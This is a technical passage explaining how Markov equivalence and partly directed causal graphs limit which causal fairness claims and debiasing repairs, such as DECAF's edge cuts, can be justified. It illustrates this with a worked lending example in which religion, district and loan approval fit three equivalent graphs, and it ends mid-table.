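# Edge direction and Markov equivalence in causal debiasing: which fairness interventions a partly known causal graph can justify

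## Causal graphs, equivalence classes and causal definitions of fairness

Causal debiasing is a group of methods that use a graph of causes and effects to find and remove discrimination in automated decisions. Discrimination here means influence that flows along the graph's arrows from a sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or religion, to a decision. Analysts use the graph to decide which columns of a dataset a fair model may take as inputs, which links to cut when they repair training data, and which variables to hold fixed when they measure bias. These choices depend on which way the arrows point, but data alone often don't determine the direction of every arrow.

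Suppose a bank wants to remove discrimination by marital status from its credit model, but its staff cannot agree on a causal graph. They run a causal discovery program, which infers causal structure from data, on the bank's records. It returns a graph in which some edges have arrowheads and others are plain lines. One of the plain lines joins marital status and income, so the data fit an arrow in either direction. If marital status affects income, a model that uses income passes part of that effect on to applicants, but it does not if income affects marital status. The bank cannot use most causal fairness methods, because they start from a fully directed graph. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) pointed out this problem in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* and proposed a method that can start from a partly directed graph.

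### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. If an arrow runs from X to Y, then X is a parent of Y. Every variable reachable from X by following arrows is a descendant of X, and X is its ancestor.

Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, give a small example from college admissions. Gender (G) influences an applicant's hobbies (H) and choice of department (D). Hobbies also influence the choice of department, and both hobbies and department influence the admission outcome (O). The admissions office hides gender from its reviewers, so there is no arrow from G to O. The joint distribution then splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents:

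$$P(g,h,d,o) = P(g)\,P(h \mid g)\,P(d \mid g,h)\,P(o \mid h,d)$$

Every DAG gives a factorisation of this kind, $P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i \mid pa_i)$, where $pa_i$ stands for the parents of $V_i$.

A factorisation implies conditional independences, and d-separation is the rule for reading them off the graph. It rests on three patterns:

- In a chain, X → Z → W, the two ends are usually dependent, but become independent once Z is given.
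- A fork, X ← Z → W, behaves in the same way.
- In a collider, X → Z ← W, the ends are independent to begin with and become dependent once Z is given. If a firm hires people who have either talent or connections, then among its employees the less talented will tend to be the better connected, even if the two traits are unrelated in the population.

A set of variables S blocks a longer path if S contains the middle node of a chain or fork on that path, or if the path has a collider and S contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. S d-separates X and W if it blocks every path between them. X and W are then independent given S in any distribution that factorises along the graph.

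To speak of interventions one needs slightly more than a distribution. A structural causal model gives each variable an equation, $V_i = f_i(pa_i, U_i)$, where $U_i$ collects the unmeasured background factors and the different $U_i$ are independent of one another. The intervention $do(X=x)$ replaces the equation for X with the constant x. In the graph, this deletes every arrow into X. In the factorisation, X's own factor drops out and the others stay as they were. If a college sent every applicant to computer science, the admission rate would be

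$$P(o \mid do(D=\text{cs})) = \sum_{g,h} P(g)\,P(h \mid g)\,P(o \mid \text{cs},h) = \sum_h P(h)\,P(o \mid \text{cs},h)$$

The ordinary conditional probability $P(o \mid D=\text{cs})$ weights hobbies by $P(h \mid D=\text{cs})$ instead, which is the mix among people who chose computer science for themselves. The two differ because hobbies are a confounder, a common cause of department and outcome. Averaging over hobbies removes the problem, and a set of variables Z that does this job is an adjustment set:

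$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

The parents of X always form an adjustment set for the effect of X on its descendants. If X has no parents, there is nothing to adjust for, and $P(y \mid do(x))$ equals $P(y \mid x)$. So the correct calculation depends on the directions of the edges that meet X, which determine its parents.

Counterfactuals concern a particular individual, and computing one takes three steps. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a tax authority that predicts fraud from income. Income I, on a scale from 0 to 1, depends on nationality N (1 for locals, 0 for immigrants) and background factors $U_I$ through the equation $I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U_I$. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. The first step, abduction, works out his background factors from what is known about him, which gives $U_I = 0.9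 - 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.2$. The second, action, sets N to 0. The third, prediction, solves the equation again with Bob's own $U_I$ and gives an income of 0.7. An auditor can feed the fraud model both versions of Bob and compare the outputs. When the evidence does not determine the background factors exactly, abduction yields a probability distribution over them, and the counterfactual is a distribution too.

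Bob's counterfactual income of 0.7 depends on both the coefficient 0.2 and the direction of the arrow between nationality status (N) and income. If income affected nationality status instead, changing N would leave his income at 0.9.

### Which graphs the data cannot tell apart

Observational data reveal a joint distribution and its independences, but different DAGs can imply exactly the same independences. Such DAGs are called Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, proved that equivalence depends on only two features of a DAG, its skeleton and its unshielded colliders. Two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they share both. The skeleton is the graph with its arrowheads removed, and an unshielded collider is a structure X → Z ← W in which no edge joins X and W.

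Three variables are enough to see why. The skeleton X – Z – W has four possible orientations:

| Graph | Factorisation | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| X → Z → W | P(x) P(z given x) P(w given z) | X and W, given Z |
| X ← Z → W | P(z) P(x given z) P(w given z) | X and W, given Z |
| X ← Z ← W | P(w) P(z given w) P(x given z) | X and W, given Z |
| X → Z ← W | P(x) P(w) P(z given x and w) | X and W, with nothing given |

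By Bayes' rule, P(x) P(z given x) and P(z) P(x given z) both equal P(x, z). This turns the first factorisation into the second, and the same step applied to Z and W turns the second into the third. The three graphs can therefore produce exactly the same distributions and form one equivalence class. The collider forms a class of its own because it makes X and W independent without conditioning on Z. If an edge also joined X and W, no independence would remain and all six acyclic orientations of the triangle would be equivalent, so a collider affects the equivalence class only when it is unshielded.

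Ni (2026) points out in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that a larger sample improves our knowledge of the distribution but cannot distinguish between explanations that produce the same distribution.

A completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG) represents an equivalence class as a single graph. An edge is directed if it has the same direction in every member of the class, and undirected otherwise. The CPDAG of the three-member class above is X – Z – W, while the collider is its own CPDAG.

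Some edges have a fixed direction even though they belong to no unshielded collider, because reversing them would create a new collider or a loop. Meek (1995), in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge*, gave four rules that find all such edges:

- Rule 1. An arrow X → Z meets a line Z – W, and no edge joins X and W. Orient Z → W. The other direction would make Z a new unshielded collider.
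- Rule 2. Two arrows X → Z → W run alongside a line X – W. Orient X → W. The other direction would close a loop.
- Rule 3. A line joins X and W. Two further variables, K and L, each have a line to X and an arrow into W, and no edge joins K and L. Orient X → W. If the arrow ran from W to X, avoiding loops would force K → X and L → X, and X would become a new unshielded collider.
- Rule 4. A line joins X and W, and another joins X and K. Arrows run K → L → W, some edge joins X and L, and no edge joins K and W. Orient X → W. If the arrow ran from W to X, avoiding loops would force L → X and then K → X, and K and W would collide at X.

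Meek proved that the first three rules are enough to get from the skeleton and unshielded colliders to the CPDAG. Rule 4 becomes necessary when someone adds background knowledge, such as that one variable precedes another in time. The procedure orients a known edge, applies all four rules until nothing changes, and then moves to the next. It fails if the knowledge contradicts an arrow already in the graph. The result is a maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graph (MPDAG), in which every undirected edge can still point either way.

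Knowing the direction of an edge can rule out more graphs in some cases than in others. In X – Z – W, learning that X → Z also orients Z → W by rule 1 and leaves a single graph, whereas learning that Z → X orients no other edge and leaves two graphs.

*Interpreting and using CPDAGs with background knowledge* (Perković, Kalisch and Maathuis, 2017) uses a four-variable example to show that MPDAGs are also harder to read than CPDAGs. The example is a CPDAG with an undirected ring B – C – D – E – B and an extra undirected edge between B and D. Ten DAGs fit it. Adding the knowledge that D → B cuts the number to five but orients no other edge. B is not an ancestor of D in any of the five, because a directed path from B to D would form a cycle with D → B. But the path B – C – D still looks as if it could become B → C → D, and a reader can rule this out only by checking the edge between D and B,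 which is not on the path. Perković and colleagues therefore call a path in an MPDAG possibly causal only if no arrow in the graph, on the path or off it, points from a later node of the path back to an earlier one. In fairness work, analysts can use this definition to find which variables the sensitive attribute might affect.

### How discovery programs arrive at a class

Testing every graph is infeasible because ten variables already allow about 4.2 × 10^18 DAGs. Discovery algorithms take one of two main approaches.

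Constraint-based algorithms test for independences. Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, describe the best known of these, PC, in three steps. First, PC draws a line between every pair of variables and deletes a line whenever it finds a set of other variables, possibly empty, given which the pair is independent. It tries the smallest sets first and stores the separating set it finds. Second, for each unshielded triple X – Z – W, it makes Z a collider if Z is not in the set that separated X from W. Third, it applies rules 1 to 3.

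Score-based algorithms compare candidate graphs by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for complexity. Greedy equivalence search (GES) moves between equivalence classes to improve the score. Best Order Score Search (BOSS), which Valério and colleagues use, searches over orderings of the variables. Both return a CPDAG. The standard scores, such as the Bayesian information criterion, are identical for all members of a class, so, like independence tests, they cannot distinguish between members.

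The guarantees behind both routes need assumptions that real data may violate. One is causal sufficiency, which means that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones. The way the sample was collected must also not depend on the variables in it. (Graphs with hidden variables need a different notation and different algorithms.)

Another assumption is faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independences except those that d-separation implies. It fails when effects cancel. For example, women applying to a college might face a direct penalty in admission but tend to choose departments with higher admission rates, and the two effects might offset each other exactly. Gender and outcome would then be independent in the data, so PC would delete the edge between them and miss the direct discrimination. Because department is not in the (empty) set that separated gender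 from outcome, PC would also wrongly make department a collider and draw an arrow from the admission outcome to the choice of department. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but near-cancellation can have the same result in a finite sample. Ni notes that finite-sample guarantees therefore often require the relevant associations to stay some distance away from zero.

The third requirement is enough data. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on the expression levels of 5,361 yeast genes measured in only 63 organisms, and shuffled the column order 25 times. Each run found roughly 5,000 edges. About 1,500 edges appeared under every ordering, while about 2,000 appeared under half of the orderings or fewer. This is an extreme case, with far more variables than samples, and the effect is minor when there are few variables, as in most fairness datasets. Still, a single CPDAG estimated from a small sample can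 have wrong arrows as well as wrong lines.

Some methods orient more edges than a CPDAG does by assuming a particular form for the equations or the noise.

### Fairness criteria

A is the sensitive attribute, X the other attributes, Y the recorded outcome and Ŷ the prediction or decision. The criteria below are grouped by what they refer to.

Some refer only to independences. Demographic parity requires $\hat{Y} \perp A$, that is

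$$P(\hat{Y} \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y} \mid A=a') \quad \text{for all } a, a'$$

Berkeley's graduate admissions in 1973 are the usual argument that this is too strict. The university admitted 34.6% of women and 44.3% of men, but women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people, and within departments there was a slight bias in their favour. Conditional fairness allows for this by comparing people who share the same values of chosen explanatory variables R:

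$$P(\hat{Y} \mid R=r, A=a) = P(\hat{Y} \mid R=r, A=a')$$

Fairness through unawareness is weaker than demographic parity or conditional fairness, since it requires only that the predictor not take A as an input. In *DECAF*, van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021) treat demographic parity and unawareness as special cases of conditional fairness, where R is empty for demographic parity and contains every attribute except A for unawareness.

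Interventional fairness refers to the effects of interventions. It uses a set of admissible variables $X_{ad}$, through which the sensitive attribute may legitimately influence the decision. An example from Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, is physical strength in hiring for a construction company: gender affects strength, but the company may still select for it. The requirement is that, for all values of A and of the admissible variables,

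$$P(\hat{Y}=y \mid do(A=a), do(X_{ad}=x_{ad})) = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid do(A=a'), do(X_{ad}=x_{ad}))$$

The idea comes from Salimi and colleagues, who used the name only for predictors that satisfy the equation no matter which variables are held fixed.

Holding a variable fixed by intervention differs from conditioning on it. If gender had no influence on hobbies in the admissions graph, it would have no effect on the outcome once department was held fixed by intervention, and the process would be interventionally fair with department as the admissible variable. But department is a collider between gender and hobbies, so the two would be associated among applicants to the same department. Because hobbies affect admission, men and women applying to the same department could then have different admission rates. Conditional fairness given department would fail, even though gender influenced the decision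 only through the choice of department.

Another group of criteria refers to paths in the graph. *DECAF* generates synthetic data one variable at a time, each from its parents, so it can remove an edge before generating the data. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (2026) describes its three settings as different cuts to the graph. Unawareness removes the direct edge from A to the outcome. Demographic parity removes every directed path from A to the outcome, and conditional fairness removes all of them except those that run through an admissible variable.

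For demographic parity, this description is looser than the original. Van Breugel and colleagues cut the outcome's link to any variable that is not d-separated from A, including those correlated with A only through a common cause. If C causes both A and the outcome Y, the path A ← C → Y is not directed, so a method that cuts only directed paths leaves it in place, and the two groups can still receive different predictions. The two versions agree if A has no causes in the graph and Y has no effects in it, because every open path out of A is then directed and Y's only links are to its own causes.

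Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced, refers to individuals. For a person with attributes x and a, the prediction must have the same distribution as it would have had if A had been different:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'}=y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a}=y \mid x, a) \quad \text{for all } y \text{ and } a'$$

Here $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction from the three steps above with A set to a', and $\hat{Y}_{a}$ is the prediction with A at its actual value. A model can satisfy unawareness but fail this criterion, or the reverse. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, an insurer predicts accidents from whether a customer drives a red car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. A model that uses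 only colour satisfies unawareness but overcharges that group. In a linear version of the example, a regression on both colour and race is counterfactually fair, because including race isolates the part of the colour preference that comes from aggression.

Counterfactual fairness needs the most knowledge. A graph alone is generally not enough to compute counterfactuals, because abduction also uses the equations, and Salimi and colleagues object that counterfactuals for individuals cannot be identified from data at all. But Kusner and colleagues prove a sufficient condition that uses only the graph. Ŷ is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A, because changing A does not change them. Zuo, Li and colleagues state the corresponding result for interventional fairness, where the predictor may also use the admissible variables.

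The causes of A are not its descendants, so a model may use them under this condition. Kusner and colleagues accept this and reply that if the result seems wrong, the list of sensitive attributes is too short. For example, a list that includes race should also include the mother's race. For the bank, income is a permitted input if it affects marital status, but the condition does not cover income if marital status affects it. The undirected edge between the two in the CPDAG is consistent with either direction.

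## A worked example: the same data, three graphs, different verdicts

With three yes-or-no variables, it is possible to work out by hand what an undirected edge does to a fairness analysis. Suppose a lender's records show each applicant's religion A (1 for the city's majority faith, 0 for a minority faith), district of residence B (1 for the north, 0 for the south) and loan outcome C (1 for approved, 0 for refused). The records have these features:

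- Half of the applicants live in the north, so P(B=1) = 0.5.
- The majority faith accounts for 80% of northerners and 20% of southerners, so P(A=1 | B=1) = 0.8 and P(A=1 | B=0) = 0.2.
- The approval rate is 70% among northerners and 30% among southerners, so P(C=1 | B=1) = 0.7 and P(C=1 | B=0) = 0.3.
- Within each district, approval is independent of religion.

For 1,000 applicants, this gives the following counts:

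| District | Religion | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Majority | 280 | 120 |
| North | Minority | 70 | 30 |
| South | Majority | 30 | 70 |
| South | Minority | 120 | 280 |

Of the 500 applicants from the majority faith, 310 got a loan, against 190 of the 500 from the minority. The same rates follow from the probabilities:

$$P(C=1 \mid A=1) = 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

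$$P(C=1 \mid A=0) = 0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.38$$

The difference, 0.24, is the demographic parity gap.

### Three histories behind one table

Religion and approval are independent within each district but dependent overall. Under the usual assumptions of faithfulness and no hidden common causes, this leaves the equivalence class religion – district – approval, which contains three graphs, and each is plausible.

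**The chain, A → B → C.** Landlords in the north turn away members of the minority faith, and the lender favours northern addresses. Kusner and colleagues describe the first link in an example about policing, where historically segregated housing makes a person's location depend on race. Van Breugel and colleagues describe both links, with race in place of religion. Their example is redlining, the practice of refusing loans to people who live in certain areas.

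**The fork, A ← B → C.** People tend to adopt the faith of the district they live in, and the lender favours northern addresses. Zuo and colleagues mention that a person's place of origin can affect their religion. *A Causal Approach for Unfair Edge Prioritization and Discrimination Removal* (2021) also uses a fork with religious belief at one end as an example of a path that does not carry unfairness from a sensitive attribute.

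**The reversed chain, A ← B ← C.** The lender ignores addresses. Successful applicants use the money to buy homes in the north, where newcomers gradually adopt the majority religion. This is possible only if the lender recorded addresses and religion some time after the loan decision.

Each graph reproduces the table exactly. For the 280 approved northerners of the majority faith, the factors are:

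- chain: P(A=1) P(B=1 | A=1) P(C=1 | B=1) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28
- fork: P(B=1) P(A=1 | B=1) P(C=1 | B=1) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28
- reversed chain: P(C=1) P(B=1 | C=1) P(A=1 | B=1) = 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28

The other seven cells work the same way, so a million more applicants would not help the lender choose between the stories.

### Where the three graphs disagree

| | Chain A → B → C | Fork A ← B → C | Reversed chain A ← B ← C |
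|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Effect of religion on approval | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor based on district is counterfactually fair | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approval rate if everyone lived in the north | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Gap after cutting the edge between B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**The effect of religion.** In the chain, no arrow enters A, so intervening on religion gives the same approval rates as observing it. The effect is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. In the fork, the intervention deletes the arrow from B to A and leaves residence as it was:

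$$P(C=1 \mid do(A=a)) = \sum_b P(b)\,P(C=1 \mid b) = 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.5$$

The answer is 0.5 for both values of a, so the effect is zero. It is also zero in the reversed chain, where the lender's decision comes first and the approval rate stays at 0.5. The same gap of 0.24 is therefore entirely an effect of religion in the chain, entirely confounding by district in the fork, and an effect of approval on religion in the reversed chain. Ni works through the same three graphs with continuous variables and Gaussian noise. In that version, the effect is the product of the two arrows' coefficients in the chain and zero in the other two graphs.

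Suppose a model uses only district, and scores northerners 0.7 and southerners 0.3. These are the best predictions possible from the records, because religion adds no information once the district is known. In the fork and the reversed chain, district is not a descendant of religion, so the model is counterfactually fair.

In the chain, it is unfair. To see by how much, we need an equation for B. One equation that fits the data puts a person in the north if $U_B < 0.2 + 0.6A$, where $U_B$ is uniform between 0 and 1. A northerner of the majority faith must have $U_B$ below 0.8. If the same person had belonged to the minority, they would live in the north only if $U_B$ were below 0.2. Given that $U_B$ is below 0.8, this has probability 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. So with probability 3/4, their score would have been 0.3 instead of 0.7.

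Other equations that fit the same data give probabilities from 3/4 up to 1. If everyone belonged to the majority faith, 80% would live in the north, and if everyone belonged to the minority, 20% would. So at least 60% of people would live in the north if they belonged to the majority and in the south if they belonged to the minority, and 60% is three quarters of 80%. The chain and the data are therefore enough to reach a verdict of unfairness, but the size of the unfairness also depends on the equation.

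The favourable verdict in the fork depends on which attributes the lender lists as sensitive. If the lender followed Kusner and colleagues' advice and added district because it is a cause of religion, the same model would be unfair in the fork as well.

Suppose a city housing programme moves everyone to the north, which sets B to 1. In the chain and the fork, the approval rate rises from 0.5 to 0.7, because the lender responds to the address. In the reversed chain, the rate stays at 0.5, because the address doesn't influence the lender. The approval gap between the faiths also closes in the reversed chain, because living in the north leads 80% of approved and 80% of refused applicants to take up the majority faith.

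Hardt, Price and Srebro made a similar point earlier in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), with two invented scenarios. In one, the most accurate score adds the protected attribute to a feature such as a driving record, which looks like profiling. In the other, the most accurate score is the applicant's wealth, and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment. They chose the numbers so that the outcome, the protected attribute and the score have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. Any test that uses only those three variables must give both scores the same verdict.

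They also looked at the correction that gives both groups the same distribution of scores among people with the same outcome. The corrected scores are numerically identical in the two scenarios, but the correction just drops the protected attribute in the profiling scenario, while in the wealth scenario it subtracts the attribute from wealth, which penalises members of the richer group. Kilbertus, Rojas Carulla and colleagues similarly concluded in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) that criteria based on observed data alone cannot determine whether a protected attribute directly influences a predictor.

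### A repair that works in every graph

The lender can still remove the gap without knowing which graph is correct. In all three, the only edge that touches C is the one between B and C. Van Breugel and colleagues prove that removing such an edge achieves demographic parity whichever way it points.

When their generator, DECAF, cuts an edge, it generates the variable at the arrowhead using a surrogate for the parent's real value, such as a random draw from the parent's overall distribution. In the chain and the fork, it draws each synthetic applicant's loan outcome as if they lived in a random district, so the approval rate is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5 for both faiths. In the reversed chain, it draws the district using a random loan outcome instead of the applicant's own, then draws religion based on the district as before. Both methods produce synthetic data with the same distribution,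 P(a, b) P(c), and no gap in approval rates between the faiths.

A model trained on these data learns to ignore the district and scores every real applicant 0.5. If we only deleted the religion column, the model would still score northerners 0.7 and southerners 0.3, so the average scores of the two faiths would remain 0.62 and 0.38.

The repair is safe only because it does not depend on edge direction. Van Breugel and colleagues note that some other authors use milder definitions of fairness that forbid only directed paths from the sensitive attribute to the outcome. A repair based on such a definition would remove the gap of 0.24 if the lender happened to pick the chain from the class, but would cut nothing and leave the whole gap if the lender picked the fork.

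The safe repair leaves the model unable to distinguish between applicants, because district was the only useful predictor in this example. The loss of predictive power was smaller, but still large, when van Breugel and colleagues used DECAF on census records to remove gender bias from a model that predicts high incomes. Cutting edges for demographic parity reduced the parity gap from 0.198 to 0.001, but it also reduced the probability that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner from 0.781 to 0.672.

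### Adding knowledge one fact at a time

Suppose the lender's staff confirm that the recorded address is the one on the application form. Approval came later, so it cannot have affected the address. This rules out C → B and leaves the chain and the fork. The city can now expect its housing programme to raise approvals from 0.5 to 0.7, because both graphs contain B → C.

The effect of religion is still either 0.24 or zero. Guo and Perković show in *Minimal enumeration of all possible total effects in a Markov equivalence class* (2020) that the effect of A on C can be computed from a partly directed graph only if every possibly causal path from A to C starts with a directed edge. With the first fact added, the path is A – B → C, which still starts with an undirected edge.

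Now suppose the lender also accepts the debatable assumption that none of the measured variables affects religion. This rules out B → A, so only the chain remains. Religion then has an effect of 0.24 on approval, and the predictor based on district is counterfactually unfair.

Knowing that religion affects district would have been enough by itself, because A → B forces B → C by Meek's rule 1. If the lender had learned the opposite, that district affects religion, two graphs would have remained, the fork and the reversed chain. The effect of religion is zero in both, so the lender would still have known it. The number of remaining graphs is therefore a poor measure of progress. The effect of religion depends on the direction of the edge at A, and the effect of the housing programme depends on the direction of the edge between B and C.

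### Claims that hold in every graph

An equivalence class justifies a claim if the claim is true in every member of the class. This is a special case of what statisticians call identification. In Ni's definition, a causal quantity is identified if it has the same value in every model under consideration that produces the observed distribution. Likewise, a repair is justified if it works in every member of the class.

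Before the lender adds any knowledge, the claim "religion affects approval" fails this test, because it is false in the fork and the reversed chain. Some weaker claims pass, including that belonging to the majority faith raises the chance of approval by between 0 and 0.24, and that religion has no effect on approval that bypasses the district. Averaging the effect over the three graphs would give 0.08, which is wrong in all of them.

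The opposite claim, "religion does not affect approval", also fails, because it is false in the chain. Failing to show discrimination does not prove there is none. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causal Humility* that this distinction is easily lost when results leave the technical team. An analysis may find no identified causal pathway from a protected attribute to an outcome, given a particular graph and set of variables, and a summary may then present this as evidence that the attribute "does not causally affect" the outcome. They argue that auditors should be able to report a question as undetermined. That is the correct answer on whether religion affects approval in the lender's original records.

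## Which fairness definitions depend on edge direction

The lender could close the gap in approval rates without knowing the direction of any edge, but it could not tell whether religion affected approval. Likewise, some fairness criteria depend only on independences, which every graph in an equivalence class shares, while others depend on directed paths, which can differ between graphs in the class. Van Breugel and colleagues raised the question of whether edge direction matters for debiasing when they presented DECAF, which enforces three definitions of fairness. They note that any graph from the correct equivalence class is sufficient for these definitions. This is correct for judging data, but it needs a qualification when a generator has to cut edges.

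### How DECAF cuts an edge

DECAF is a generative adversarial network: a generator produces artificial records, and a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator contains a separate small network for each variable. The network for $X_i$ reads the values already generated for the parents of $X_i$, plus random noise $Z_i$:

$$\hat{X}_i = G_i(\widehat{pa}_i, Z_i)$$

To cut an arrow $X_j \to X_i$, DECAF replaces $X_j$ with its surrogate only in the input to $G_i$. Other networks that take $X_j$ as input still receive the row's own value. For example, if the cut arrow runs from religion to approval, the approval network receives the religion of a random applicant, while the district network still receives the religion in the row.

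All this happens after training, when the generator produces data, so one trained generator can serve several fairness definitions. The drawback, as *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* points out, is that a network may receive combinations of parent values that were absent from its training data.

### Criteria that need only independences

Van Breugel and colleagues judge synthetic data by taking the best predictor that someone could train on them and applying it to the original population. The choice of population matters because a classifier trained on synthetic data with a low parity gap can still have a high parity gap in its predictions for real people, as Eitan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models*.

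The best predictor of Y needs only Y's Markov boundary, which consists of Y's parents, its children and the other parents of those children. Once the boundary is known, no other variable adds information about Y. Write G for the original graph, G′ for the graph after the cuts, and $\partial_{G'}Y$ for the boundary of Y in G′. Proposition 1 then gives a sufficient condition for conditional fairness with explanatory variables R:

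$$B \perp_G A \mid R \quad \text{for every } B \in \partial_{G'}Y$$

The symbol $\perp_G$ means d-separation in G. Members of R satisfy the condition automatically. The proposition holds because the prediction is a function of variables that are independent of A given R.

Three corollaries turn this into lists of cuts:

- **Corollary 1, conditional fairness.** Cut the edge between Y and every member of its boundary that is not d-separated from A given R.
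- **Corollary 2, unawareness.** Cut the edge between A and Y, if there is one. For every shared child C of A and Y, also cut either A → C or Y → C.
- **Corollary 3, demographic parity.** Cut the edge between Y and every member of its boundary that is not d-separated from A with nothing given.

The extra step in Corollary 2 deals with colliders. If A and Y both cause C, then A helps predict Y once we know C, just as connections helped predict talent among a firm's employees. The best predictor would therefore use A even without an edge between A and Y.

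Whether existing data meet one of these conditions does not depend on which member of the class we pick, because all members have the same d-separations, by definition, and the same Markov boundaries. We get a DAG's moral graph by joining any two variables that have a common child and dropping the arrowheads, and Y's neighbours in that graph are exactly Y's Markov boundary. *Polyhedral Geometry of Degree-Bounded Characteristic Imset Polytopes* (2026) notes that the skeleton and the unshielded colliders determine the moral graph, so equivalent DAGs have the same moral graph and therefore the same Markov boundaries. Troyano Olivas, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Moral Graph Recovery of Discrete Probability Distributions*, recover the moral graph from observational data without first finding a DAG.

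But the boundary alone is not enough. *Polyhedral Geometry* gives two DAGs on a ring of four variables with the same skeleton and moral graph but colliders in different places. With the variables named A, K, Y and R, the first graph is A → K ← Y ← R → A and the second is K → A → R ← Y ← K. The outcome Y is independent of A given R in the first graph but not in the second. The graphs are not Markov equivalent, so an analyst could tell them apart from data, but not from the moral graph alone.

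A method can enforce conditional fairness without using any edge directions. *Structure Selection for Fairness-Constrained Differentially Private Data Synthesis* (Ghahramanpour and Milani, 2026) presents PrivCI, which generates synthetic data from an undirected tree of associations and adds noise to protect individuals' privacy. PrivCI builds the tree one edge at a time and rejects any edge that would create a path from a protected attribute to the outcome that bypasses the admissible attributes. Separation in such a tree implies conditional independence, so the generated outcome is independent of the protected attribute given the admissible ones, whatever the true edge directions are. PrivCI's closest predecessor, PreFair, starts from a causal requirement about directed paths but also enforces it on an undirected tree. This is stricter than necessary, because it removes every path that bypasses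 the admissible attributes, whether or not the path is directed.

### Criteria that need directed paths

Van Breugel and colleagues also list four criteria that forbid only certain directed paths. Two of them, direct and indirect discrimination, come from *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016), which also measures how much of an effect travels along each path. The other two come from *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas Carulla and colleagues).

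| Criterion | Forbidden paths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination | The arrow from A to the decision | Race → loan |
| Indirect discrimination | Directed paths through an attribute whose use cannot be justified | Race → postcode → loan |
| Potential proxy discrimination | Directed paths through a variable chosen as a proxy for A | Race → name → loan |
| Unresolved discrimination | Directed paths that avoid every "resolving" variable | Gender → admission, where choice of department is resolving |

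A resolving variable is one that A influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. If there are no resolving variables, a decision is free of unresolved discrimination when no directed path runs from A to the decision. Kilbertus and colleagues describe this as a causal analogue of demographic parity, but unlike demographic parity, it allows A and the decision to be dependent through a common cause.

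In the class religion – district – approval, only the chain contains a directed path from religion to approval, so a lender that regards district as a proxy for religion has a path to cut only in the chain. Kilbertus and colleagues require a proxy to be a descendant of A and a resolving variable to be influenced by A. District meets neither requirement in the fork, where the arrow runs from district to religion. A lender that cannot orient that edge therefore does not know whether district can be called a proxy.

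(When Kilbertus and colleagues prove that observed data alone cannot settle such questions, they do not use Markov equivalence. The two graphs in their proof are not equivalent, and they produce the same distribution only because faithfulness fails.)

If we know a little more, some path-based criteria no longer depend on the remaining edge directions. Direct discrimination is the easiest case, because the skeleton shows whether A and the decision are joined, and if the decision came after A, any edge between them must run from A to the decision.

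Unresolved discrimination needs the root assumption, that no measured variable causes A. All graphs in the class that satisfy this assumption agree on whether there is unresolved discrimination. If the resolving variables are deleted from each graph, the reduced graphs are still equivalent to one another. This is because, as *Polyhedral Geometry* notes, the remaining variables keep the same skeleton and unshielded colliders they had in the whole graph. If one reduced graph has a directed path from A to Y, then A and Y are d-connected in all of them, so each has a path between A and Y with no collider. Since A has no causes, this path starts with an arrow out of A. With no collider, every later arrow must also point toward Y, so the path is directed.

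The root assumption does not settle indirect or proxy discrimination. Suppose religion affects both district and income, the lender decides by income alone, and an undirected edge joins district and income:

- If people in the north find better-paid work, the graph contains religion → district → income → approval. This path runs through district, so the lender has to cut district → income to remove it.
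- If people with higher incomes move north, no directed path to approval passes through district, and there is nothing to cut.

Both graphs have the same skeleton and no unshielded colliders, so analysts cannot tell them apart with any amount of data on these four variables. Analysts who pursue counterfactual fairness by choosing inputs have to know which variables are descendants of A, so this approach also depends on edge direction, as the path-based criteria do.

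### A triangle in which the cuts depend on the graph

Corollary 2 involves shared children, and whether C is a shared child of A and Y depends on the directions of two edges. So unawareness may be the same property in every graph in a Markov equivalence class, while the cuts it requires differ from one graph to another. The smallest example is a triangle joining A, C and Y.

Suppose the lender had also favoured the majority faith within each district. As before, 80% of the majority faith and 20% of the minority live in the north, and each faith has 500 applicants. The approvals are now:

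| District C | Majority faith (A = 1) | Minority faith (A = 0) |
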